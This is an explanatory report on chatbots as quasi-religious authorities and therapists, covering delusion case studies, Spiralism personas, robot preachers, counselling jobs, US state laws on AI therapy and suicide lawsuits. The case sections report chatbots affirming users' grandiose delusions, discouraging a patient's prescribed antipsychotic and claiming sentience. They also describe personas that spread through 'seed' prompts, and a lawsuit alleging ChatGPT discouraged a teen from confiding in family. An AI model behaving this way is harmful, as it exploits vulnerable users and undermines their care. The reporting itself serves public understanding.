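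General assistants rarely preach unless asked. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports studies in which Americans expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of answers to moral and life questions, depending on the topic, but the models mentioned it in only 5% to 16%. Every model steered users towards some beliefs, with a bias in favour of Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. This bias is a reason to be careful about asking a chatbot which religion to join, but a chatbot that favours three different religions isn't teaching a doctrine of its own.

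Waleed Kadous developed Ansari, a chatbot for Muslims. In *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, an article first published in *The Economist*, he says that models often focus on the user and not on the user's community, so believers may drift towards a more individual kind of religion. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about AI cults, because a cult leader wants everyone to believe the same thing.

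### Users who believe they are chosen

A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history went to a British emergency department after a week of euphoria and racing thoughts. He had slept about five hours in total over six nights. Shah and Morrin (2026) report the case in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The symptoms began after an event where he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then talked to ChatGPT at great length about what he took to be a spiritual awakening.

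When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It placed him in a lineage of artists and prophets and suggested how to brand his revelations. When he asked why he was in hospital, it answered that an inner awakening can look like mania from the outside. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason.

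It is hard to tell how much ChatGPT affected what happened, though a guru who could turn a follower against his doctors would have real power over him. Shah and Morrin think the drugs more likely caused the episode. Some of ChatGPT's advice was sensible, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. The man also stopped taking olanzapine again weeks later, after agreeing to restrict his use of chatbots, and he kept improving without it.

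In other case reports, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's influence from other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 report, describes a woman who came to believe that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant at the time. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, a fever and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors also investigated physical illness.

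In many of these conversations, the chatbot treats the user as the one with special gifts, which in terms of Weber's charismatic authority makes the user the prophet and the chatbot the first follower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a group in which users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and the AI replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users typically made the claim first, repeatedly asked the AI to confirm it, and made more elaborate claims after each confirmation.

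*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One user wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions, and tried to found a church.

The chatbot often gained a special status too. It claimed or implied that it was sentient in all but one of the 19 logs, and every user came to treat it as sentient. Some users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. However, people can think a chatbot is conscious without worshipping it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) grades beliefs in chatbot consciousness by severity and reserves the most severe grade for those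 tied to ideas such as salvation or an all-knowing AI.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of cases, 185 reports that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Religious themes appeared in 18 and mystical themes in 17. A report could have both, so between 18 and 35 of the 102 had spiritual content.

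These people had chosen to report harm, so the collection can't show how common such delusions are. It also doesn't show that chatbots usually confirm them, since the clinicians found clear signs of that in only 50 of the 102 reports. Many reports were too short to judge.

### New delusions and existing illness

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives the best-known estimate of how often this happens, reporting that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin note that this is about 560,000 people. But roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, over 2.5 million of them would have it even if they had never used a chatbot. OpenAI's figure therefore shows that many people talk to ChatGPT while seriously ill, but not how many ChatGPT made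 ill or how many of their delusions were religious.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described a chatbot making their psychosis worse. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the real number is probably higher.

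Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary things like finding recipes. This could mean that people are most vulnerable to a flattering chatbot when a psychotic illness is just beginning. But most of the 28 already had a psychiatric history, since 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in 6, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

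Morrin and colleagues' reports seem to suggest the opposite, with a new mental illness suspected in 45% and a worsening of an old one in 11%. But almost half of the reports came from relatives and other people close to the user, and their form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of these people mentioned an earlier diagnosis, compared with 55% of the users who wrote for themselves. They were also much more likely to describe an illness that seemed new. Some of those illnesses were probably old ones that nobody had mentioned, and the clinicians who rated the reports often disagreed about whether an illness was new.

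A case from a Canadian clinic shows why the order of events matters. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". His parents reported only after six weeks of treatment, with limited improvement, that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Someone who first met him then could easily have concluded that the chatbot had given him the mission.

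A chatbot can probably strengthen a delusion that is already forming, and may occasionally start one. Cult leaders, by contrast, mostly persuade people who are more or less well rather than psychotic, and keep them for years.

### How long persuasion lasts

Experiments with healthy volunteers show that one conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe, sometimes for months. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

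Political persuasion fades faster than persuasion against conspiracy theories. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion With Conversational AI* (2025). When they contacted some participants again after a month, about two fifths of the original change in opinion remained. People who change their minds about taxes will soon hear the other side, but they may not hear a good argument again for a conspiracy theory they have dropped.

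Religions don't rely on a single conversation. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points on a 100-point scale of belief, and 40% of any gain survives for a month. If they talk once a month, the total gain will level off at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If they talk once a week, about 80.8% of the gain survives until the next conversation, and the total levels off at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.808) ≈ 52 points.

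This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. Still, it suggests that a chatbot someone talks to every evening could have far more influence than these experiments measured.

Neither experiment tested a religious doctrine or asked people to give anything up for their new beliefs. Agreeing with a chatbot on a questionnaire is much easier than handing over your savings. Cult leaders also try hard to keep followers from getting second opinions, whereas chatbots are as available to doubters as to believers. After he recovered, Shah and Morrin's patient gave one of his prompts to a different model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor.

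### Spiralism and other groups

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions a group of chatbot users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences that don't count as mental illness. Some of them have found one another online. Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and found many that followed a similar course.

In the typical case, which began in April 2025, a GPT-4o user announced that they had "awakened" a persona, a character with its own name and a mystical way of writing. The user and the persona, who called themselves a "dyad", posted a manifesto about the persona's consciousness, then started a project such as a website, a Discord server or a new section of Reddit. By the summer, some of these accounts were posting almost entirely AI-written text, and users were passing messages between their personas. Much of this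 text was about "the Spiral", a symbol of unity, self-awareness and growth. Lopez calls these ideas Spiralism.

Lopez thinks the personas did much of the organising. The projects were very similar across users, and most users didn't seem like people who would have started one on their own. Personas also spread through "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Personas can spread this way without anyone intending it, because a persona whose messages encourage users to post seeds will soon have more copies than one whose messages don't.

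But humans did everything that required an account. They posted the seeds, and opened new sections of Reddit after moderators removed them from the old ones. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often started with a seed they had come across, so another person's post may have come before the "awakening". A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that these users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings in danger. If so, they are acting out of misguided altruism, and it would be a mistake to think of them as hosts controlled by a parasite.

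The similarity between projects doesn't require a common organiser either, because people who share an interest in mysticism and use the same model will get similar text from it. Lopez also found personas that opposed Spiralism, and these seemed simply to reflect their users' opinions. To find out whether users or chatbots were leading, researchers would need complete transcripts showing which of them first proposed each project.

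As a group, Spiralists have little of what holds a cult together. They don't live or work together, and each has their own persona instead of a common leader. Lopez isn't sure they share an ideology. Someone who loses interest can leave the forum without losing a home or a spouse. Lopez worked from public posts and didn't count members or follow them over time, so it isn't clear how many people were involved or how long they stayed.

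Isolation is much better documented than group membership. It appeared in 57% of Morrin and colleagues' reports, and relationship breakdown in 33%. Cults also cut people off from friends and family, but cult members have each other, while most of the people in these reports seem to have ended up alone with a chatbot.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded the best-known organised AI religion, Way of the Future, in 2015 to promote the worship of a godhead based on artificial intelligence. He later closed it, and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. The church was about AI, but no AI recruited its members or ran its affairs. Similarly, the user who tried to found a church with ChatGPT's encouragement would have led it as its prophet.

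### Robot preachers

Authority is easier to study in temples than in cults. At Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, a robot called Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra. Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors leaving the temple for *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023). Some had heard Mindar and others had heard a human priest. Each visitor received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could donate any of it to the temple.

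Among visitors who heard the priest, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who heard the robot, Mindar. Visitors also rated priests as more credible than the robot, at 3.51 against 3.12 out of 5, based partly on whether the preacher seemed to be a good role model and to believe the sermon. But visitors chose which building to enter, the sermons were different, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in a god, compared with 62% of the priest's. Adjusting for belief and earlier donations made the gap only slightly smaller.

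The difference in donations came mainly from visitors who thought highly of human priests. Hearing the robot made almost no difference to donations from visitors who thought less of priests. If the same is true of chatbots, they will compete best for people who have already lost faith in the clergy.

Jackson and colleagues then ran a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, assigning a robot preacher to some days and a human one to others. Both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human on a five-point scale. Those who heard the robot also donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers or pass on the message. The study lasted only two weeks, so the researchers had at most 14 days to assign, and a few unusually generous days could have affected the result.

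In a third study, which used no robot, Jackson and colleagues gave 274 people, recruited as Christians, the same written sermon. They told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI had. Participants then rated how religiously committed they would feel if they heard the sermon at their place of worship. The average was 6.41 out of 10 among those who thought a preacher had written it and 5.41 among those who thought an AI had. Participants also rated the AI as less credible and less likeable than the preacher, and much less capable of thinking or feeling.

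These results conflict with the Swedish trial of therapy feedback, where telling people that they were hearing from an AI did them no detectable harm. Comments on homework can be useful whoever writes them, but a sermon asks people to live by something they can't check, so it may matter more whether the preacher believes it.

None of the three studies tested a conversation. People can't ask Mindar questions or confide in it, and the Christians read their sermon before ChatGPT existed. The Barna survey suggests that many people have since become comfortable with AI advice. But only 30% agreed, and people may still find it easier to trust AI advice on a particular problem than to accept a machine as a religious authority.

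### Why a leader's sacrifices matter

Jackson and colleagues explain their results with a theory from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Anyone can claim to believe something, so people look for actions that would be foolish if the claim were false. Henrich calls these actions credibility-enhancing displays. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing after eating one. Celibacy, fasting and poverty may work the same way for priests.

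The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that half of all would-be prophets are sincere, and that 80% of the sincere ones would give up marriage for their beliefs, but only 10% of the frauds. After seeing a prophet do so, a follower should put the probability that the prophet is sincere at

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

A chatbot can write that it has given up everything for the truth, but it could write that just as easily if it were false. A follower who started with a 0.5 probability that the chatbot was sincere should therefore stay at 0.5. However well it writes, a chatbot can't give stronger evidence of sincerity, because it has no money, body or family to risk.

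Some evidence from outside the temples supports the theory. People who grew up around adults who acted on their religious beliefs are more likely to be religious themselves. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, those adults also ran religious households, and their children may have stayed religious because of social pressure.

Cult leaders are hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader must make sacrifices to be believed. The Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had 93 Rolls-Royces, and his followers didn't take this as a sign that he was insincere. They gave up money and careers themselves, and seeing those sacrifices may have been enough to persuade new members. If followers can persuade one another through their own sacrifices, a leader who risks nothing can still have a following, and so in principle could a chatbot.

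People have also shown great devotion to things that can't suffer. According to Sikh tradition, Guru Gobind Singh named the Sikh scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as his successor in 1708, and Sikhs have honoured it as their living guru ever since. Ancient Greek cities consulted the oracle at Delphi before going to war. People still open the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, alone at home to ask what they should do. Many religions have grown for centuries after their founders died and could no longer make visible sacrifices.

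However, all of these had human help. Two of the Sikh gurus who came before the scripture died for their faith, and Delphi had priests. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) observes that people's trust in forces beyond their understanding has always passed through clergy, texts and communities. The *I Ching* is probably the closest match to a chatbot, since people use it privately whenever they like. It has had great influence, but consulting it doesn't make anyone a member of a group or oblige them to obey it.

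Scriptures also stay the same, so believers can study them together and argue over what they mean. A chatbot gives each person a different answer, and the company behind it can change or withdraw the model at any time. Users of the personas that Lopez studied had already run into this problem and wrote "spores", files describing a persona in enough detail for another model to continue it. These users may have been reinventing scripture, since a spore is a text that outlasts its author.

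A chatbot can also gain authority by speaking as someone who already has it. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) reports interviews with Hindus about AI that imitates gods. One man had seen videos in which Krishna said things that aren't in the *Gita*, a Hindu scripture, and he felt it was very wrong for a chatbot to claim to give Krishna's answers. Participants feared that such systems could make invented teachings appear to have divine authority, a fear that makes sense only if some believers would accept the imitation.

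### Human leaders who use chatbots

A human leader could make the sacrifices and leave much of the talking to a chatbot. Speaking to each of 2,000 followers for half an hour a month would take 1,000 hours, and a month has only about 730. A chatbot trained on the leader's sermons could hold all of those conversations, repeat the doctrine every evening and record what each follower confessed. Followers who confided their doubts to it would be telling the leader without realising it.

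In a December 2025 survey of 442 Protestant pastors, more than 41% used AI in Bible study or sermon preparation, according to Christianity Daily. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that the Christian chatbot Cross And Faith carries a notice that it is meant to complement pastoral care, not replace it. The chatbot returned a 404 error when asked why God lets bad things happen to good people.

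Leaders who hand over too much to a chatbot may lose some of their authority. In the Singapore experiment, visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple itself 0.80 points less credible, which helped to explain why they donated less. A cult leader could try to avoid this by presenting the chatbot as a sacred text he had written, or by letting followers believe that he was typing the messages himself. The second approach would fail once followers noticed that he was answering more people at once than one person could.

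## Jobs, businesses and licensing laws so far

The US has more counsellors and bartenders than before, according to the latest government figures, but no agency counts cult leaders. Chatbots may still have taken some customers from counsellors and bartenders, because a trade can grow while losing some clients.

### Counsellors' jobs and pay

The United States had 533,400 substance abuse, behavioural disorder and mental health counsellors in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations*. The bureau projects that their number will grow 18.4% to 631,400 by 2035, compared with 3.5% growth for all occupations. It counts marriage and family therapists separately and projects that their number will grow 13.5% from 76,300.

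Actual changes in employment are better evidence than projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' previous profile of the trade, *Substance Abuse, Behavioral Disorder, and Mental Health Counselors*, gave a figure of 483,500 for 2024. That implies the number of counsellors rose by 49,900, or 10%, in a single year, when the bureau had expected a rise of 81,000 over the decade. Revisions to the estimates may account for part of the increase, but there is no sign that the trade is shrinking.

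The median counsellor's annual pay rose only 0.3% between May 2024 and May 2025, from $59,190 to $59,350, while the median for all workers rose 3%. This may be because a trade growing this fast takes on a lot of beginners, who earn less and pull the median down. Competition from free chatbots could also hold pay down, but that is less likely because marriage and family therapists do similar work and their median pay rose 5%, from $63,780 to $66,940.

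The job figures are least informative about counsellors in private practice, whom chatbots probably threaten most. A survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found 491,930 counsellors on payrolls in May 2025, but it leaves out the self-employed. Many private-practice clients pay for their own sessions, so they have the most to save by switching to a chatbot. Even a count that included every private practice could miss lost work, because a counsellor who goes from 25 clients a week to 15 would still be counted as having one job.

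The official category also includes counsellors most people wouldn't think of, such as addiction counsellors in prisons and residential centres. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects growth partly because more courts are making counselling part of a sentence. Offenders can't meet that requirement by talking to ChatGPT, so growth in this kind of work is poor evidence about people who can choose whom to confide in.

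### How a shortage can hide lost clients

Suppose a town's counsellors have room for 200 clients, and 260 people want to see one. If a chatbot draws away 40 of them, the counsellors are still fully booked and nobody loses a job, but the waiting list shrinks from 60 to 20. If it draws away another 40, only 180 people want a counsellor and 20 places are empty. Employment figures would miss the first 40 lost clients and half of the next 40.

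The students who became less inclined to seek therapy after using Kai could go unnoticed in the same way if other people took the appointments they would have booked.

The Oregon Employment Department's *Strong Demand Projected for Mental Health Professionals in Oregon* (2026) cites a state council's finding that Oregon has too few mental health workers to meet demand. Mental health occupations accounted for about 4% of online job advertisements between June 2025 and June 2026, but only about 1% of jobs. Counsellors had 7,190 advertisements, the most of any mental health occupation. The department thinks high turnover is probably part of the reason there are so many advertisements, because an employer who loses two people in a year advertises the same job twice. The advertisements therefore exaggerate the shortage, but they show that employers were still looking for counsellors well after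 chatbots became popular.

If counsellors were losing clients to chatbots, waiting lists would shrink before job numbers fell. But waiting lists also shrink when more counsellors qualify, so researchers would need to know how many people had asked for appointments to tell which was the cause.

Lost work would not necessarily lead to redundancies either. In its 2024 profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 48,300 openings for counsellors a year, with 8,100 coming from growth and 40,200 from the need to replace people who retired or changed occupation. If employers left one in five of the replacement posts empty, the occupation would stop growing without anyone being dismissed.

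### Why the 18% isn't evidence about chatbots

The official job projection is poor evidence that counselling is safe from AI, though supporters of that view sometimes cite it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes its figures as what would happen under certain assumptions, rather than a forecast. One assumption is that technology will progress at about its historical pace, and the Bureau warns that if progress is much faster, the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Another is full employment in the final year, so the totals couldn't show mass unemployment caused by AI.

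The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for some occupations to account for AI, but cautiously. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists the fields where the bureau expects most of the changes: computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and law. Counselling and food service are not on the list. The 18% is therefore roughly what would happen if demand kept growing and chatbots made little difference, so citing it as evidence that they will make little difference would be circular.

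Employment projections can also be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. In an older table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 641,300 bartenders in 2022 and projected 662,600 for 2032, but there were already 756,700 by 2024. Bars were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, which probably explains most of the error.

### Bartenders, robots and baristas

That rise of 18% in two years coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, so bars clearly haven't lost most of their customers to chatbots. In its latest profile of bartenders, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth from here, to 801,500 jobs in 2034. It expects a larger and richer population to spend more on food, drink and entertainment. Bartenders earned a median of $16.12 an hour in 2024, including tips, against $23.80 for all workers. At that wage, a machine would have to be quite cheap to save a bar much money.

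Robot bars, where mechanical arms mix drinks that customers order on a screen, have operated on cruise ships and in Las Vegas since the 2010s. They automate the most visible part of the job, but someone still has to do the rest, such as checking identification and noticing when a customer has had too much to drink. Bartending has still grown nationally since these bars opened.

The law also supports the part of a bartender's job that involves serving alcohol, though no state requires a bar to employ anyone who will listen to customers. Most states set a minimum age of 18 for people who serve alcohol, and many require them to take a course in serving it responsibly.

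A change in the number of bartenders would be hard to attribute to machines, because people may also simply be drinking less. The number of bartenders a country needs is roughly

drinks sold ÷ drinks served per bartender.

Bars need 10% fewer bartenders if sales fall by 10% and nothing else changes, or if sales stay the same but better equipment lets each bartender serve 11% more drinks. Job counts alone can't distinguish these cases, but drinks served per bartender can, because that figure rises only when automation or something else saves labour.

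If companion chatbots kept people at home in the evening, the figures would look the same as if people were drinking less alcohol. The effect would be largest in places where people go mainly to drink and talk, which employ only 24% of bartenders. Full-service restaurants employ 41%, and few diners choose a restaurant so they can talk to the bartender.

Starbucks has tried automating a similar business. According to Imas, the company spent several years mechanising its coffee-making and running its shops with fewer workers, then concluded that this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per shop and rolling back automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay, and that "small details and hospitality drive satisfaction".

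Imas sees this as a sign that customers want hospitality, part of his relational sector, even when a machine can make the product. The example is encouraging for bartenders because Starbucks was risking its own money. But the company changed several things at once, and two of the three that Niccol mentioned were crockery and furniture. More baristas also shorten queues, so customers may have been responding partly to faster service. To measure how much customers valued the staff themselves, Starbucks would have had to add staff in some shops and only the better seats in others.

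### Call centres

Employment in call centers, where the work also consists of talking, had fallen 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The decline started in rich countries as AI chatbots were spreading. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

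The timing is consistent with automation but doesn't prove it, and some places are still hiring. The Philippine industry association estimates that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). Some of the decline in rich countries could therefore be work moving abroad, although that wouldn't explain a fall in the global total.

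In an older table, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall 5.5% between 2022 and 2032, from 2.98 million to 2.82 million. TechInformed reports that the bureau now expects computers to handle more of the representatives' conversations as speech and language technology improves.

People who ring a call centre mostly want a refund or a working internet connection, and many would be happy never to speak to anyone. The company chooses who answers, and it saves on wages if a machine can do the job, even if some callers would have preferred a person. Counselling clients usually have more choice, but an insurer that pays for their sessions could also save money by offering a chatbot first and approving a human counsellor only for people who didn't improve.

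Such a decline can also be slow. The call centres' loss of 5.3% in just under three years is about 2% a year. If chatbots were taking work from counsellors at the same rate, the effect would be very hard to see in a trade whose numbers had just risen by 10%.

### Which states restrict AI therapy

Unlike call centre workers, mental health counsellors have a licence to protect them. Every state requires one, which means passing a national exam and completing supervised clinical work. Since 2025, several states have used this system to keep AI out of therapy.

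Illinois passed the best-known of these laws in August 2025. Its sponsor, state representative Bob Morgan, said he had heard from a therapist about a chatbot that told someone with an addiction to take more drugs. According to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025), the law bars chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness and from being marketed as able to do so. Therapists may use AI only for administrative work such as scheduling and taking notes.

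The Illinois law was meant to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health workers, according to a state press release quoted in MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025).

The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. Illinois may therefore allow an AI pastor but not an AI therapist, even if a grieving user would tell both the same things. The state's professional regulator enforces the law and can impose civil penalties after a hearing (DLA Piper, 2025), up to $10,000 per violation.

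Nevada prohibits AI systems programmed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them. Companies also can't claim that their systems can provide such care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025). The maximum penalty is $15,000. School staff may use AI to tidy up their notes, but may not give it a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis (Quartz, 2026). Licensed professionals can use it for paperwork if they check the results.

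Utah allows mental health chatbots, but suppliers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and the law limits what suppliers can do with users' information. A supplier has a defence if it has documented how it built the system and filed a safety policy with the state. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* (2025) notes that the policy must provide for a licensed therapist to help develop and review the chatbot, and must put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. A companion app that made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, like those De Freitas and colleagues tested, would have trouble meeting that standard.

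Five more states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health (*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Four of the laws are in force, and Rhode Island's takes effect in January.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2025 | No AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional |
| Utah | 2025 | Mental health chatbots allowed, but suppliers must disclose that they are AI |
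| Illinois | August 2025 | No diagnosis or treatment by AI; therapists may use it only for administration |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No mental health services delivered independently by AI |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No AI that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on how licensed professionals use AI |
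| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; no independent treatment decisions by AI |

The list in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) differs slightly, with Idaho among the states that had enacted a law by April. California has taken a narrower approach, extending its ban on impersonating health professionals to AI, according to the Ohio House's *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*.

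Differences between state laws matter for jobs. In the Swedish trial, a psychologist read every message the AI wrote before a patient saw it. A service like that would probably be illegal in Illinois, because writing to patients about their treatment isn't administrative work. It might be legal in Maine, where the law prohibits only therapy without a licensed professional.

If a state lets therapists use AI to draft their messages to patients, licensing may protect few jobs. A therapist who spends 20 minutes a week writing to each patient can look after 90 patients in 30 hours. If checking an AI draft takes 5 minutes instead, the same therapist can look after 360. Every patient would still have a human therapist, as the law requires, but the service would need only a quarter as many therapists for the same number of patients. To keep all the jobs, cheaper treatment would have to attract four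 times as many patients.

### Laws written for therapy apps

ChatGPT may fall outside many of these laws, although far more people confide in it than in any therapy app. Tennessee's law depends on how a system is described. OpenAI doesn't advertise ChatGPT as a therapist, so the law would apply only if the chatbot represented itself as one. Nevada's depends on what the maker programmed the system to do, and OpenAI could argue that it programmed ChatGPT to help with almost anything.

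Rules about what a system does, like those in Illinois and Vermont, could reach further. Suppose someone in Chicago describes a panic attack to ChatGPT. The chatbot explains what panic does to the body, then suggests writing down the frightening thought and testing it against the evidence. This is a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy and appears in many self-help books. A regulator who called the reply treatment would have to explain why those books are legal, while calling it information would leave most emotional use of chatbots unregulated.

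Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* (2025) states an obvious objection to such bans in its title. If a ban removes specialised apps from the market, some of their users will ask ChatGPT instead of going to a counsellor. The specialised apps sometimes have better safeguards. In the Kai trial, for example, licensed clinicians reviewed messages that the software had flagged. A ban could therefore leave people with less human supervision.

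The laws are partly justified, though, because someone who believes an app is a qualified therapist may stop looking for a real one, and many apps have never had a proper trial. A rule against false claims, such as Tennessee's narrow law, addresses this problem without restricting where people seek comfort, so it may bring much of the benefit of a broad law. It would do less to protect counsellors' jobs, because a company could still sell the same conversations as "wellness coaching".

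The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If offering an app in Nevada is one violation, the maximum penalty of $15,000 is a minor expense for a large company. If every conversation is a violation, 10,000 conversations could cost $150 million.

### Suicide cases and the states' lawsuits

The deaths that have most alarmed legislators involved chatbots not sold as therapy. The article on the Ohio House site cites the suicides of teenagers who had used these chatbots as a reason to regulate mental health chatbots. A law covering only therapy apps might not have applied in any of these cases.

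Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, killed himself. Her complaint alleged, among other things, that the app passed itself off as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. The defendant companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

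The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it later discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot that repeatedly recommends a crisis line may still write something harmful in between. It can also keep the conversation going when a counsellor would have called his parents.

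In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They also say the chatbot fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

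A state that sues over misleading safety claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death, as the family in the Raine case does. That is hard to prove because a family has to show what would have happened without ChatGPT, and people who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot are often already in danger.

### How often chatbots do harm

Lawsuits can show that something went wrong, but not how often. An August 2026 review of 119 papers on chatbot harms found that the rates of harm are unknown.

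The same number of lawsuits could reflect very different rates of harm. Suppose 16 families sue over a product with 800 million weekly users. If every harmed user's family sues, the product has harmed one user in 50 million. If only one in a thousand does, it has harmed 16,000 people, or one in 50,000. Families may not know that a relative was confiding in a chatbot, and some who know won't want to sue, so the number of lawsuits is probably well below the number of people harmed. But some lawsuits may blame a chatbot for a death it had no part in, which would inflate the count.

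Researchers would also need to count the people a chatbot had helped. OpenAI estimates that about a million users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever ChatGPT writes, and others may live because it persuaded them to phone someone. A collection of harms includes neither group. To estimate the net effect, researchers would have to follow people at similar risk who did and didn't use chatbots, and compare how many in each group attempted suicide.

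Without such figures, legislators can't tell whether a ban on AI therapy makes people safer. They would need to compare the chatbot with whatever its users would turn to instead, which might be a counsellor, a friend or nobody. Human counsellors lose clients to suicide too, so a single death doesn't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a counsellor.

### Accountability without a licence

When a counsellor makes a serious mistake, the client can complain to a licensing board, which judges the counsellor's conduct against what a competent professional would have done. The board can revoke the licence even if the client can't prove that the mistake caused any injury. ChatGPT's users have to sue OpenAI instead, usually by arguing that the product was defective or that the company misled them about it.

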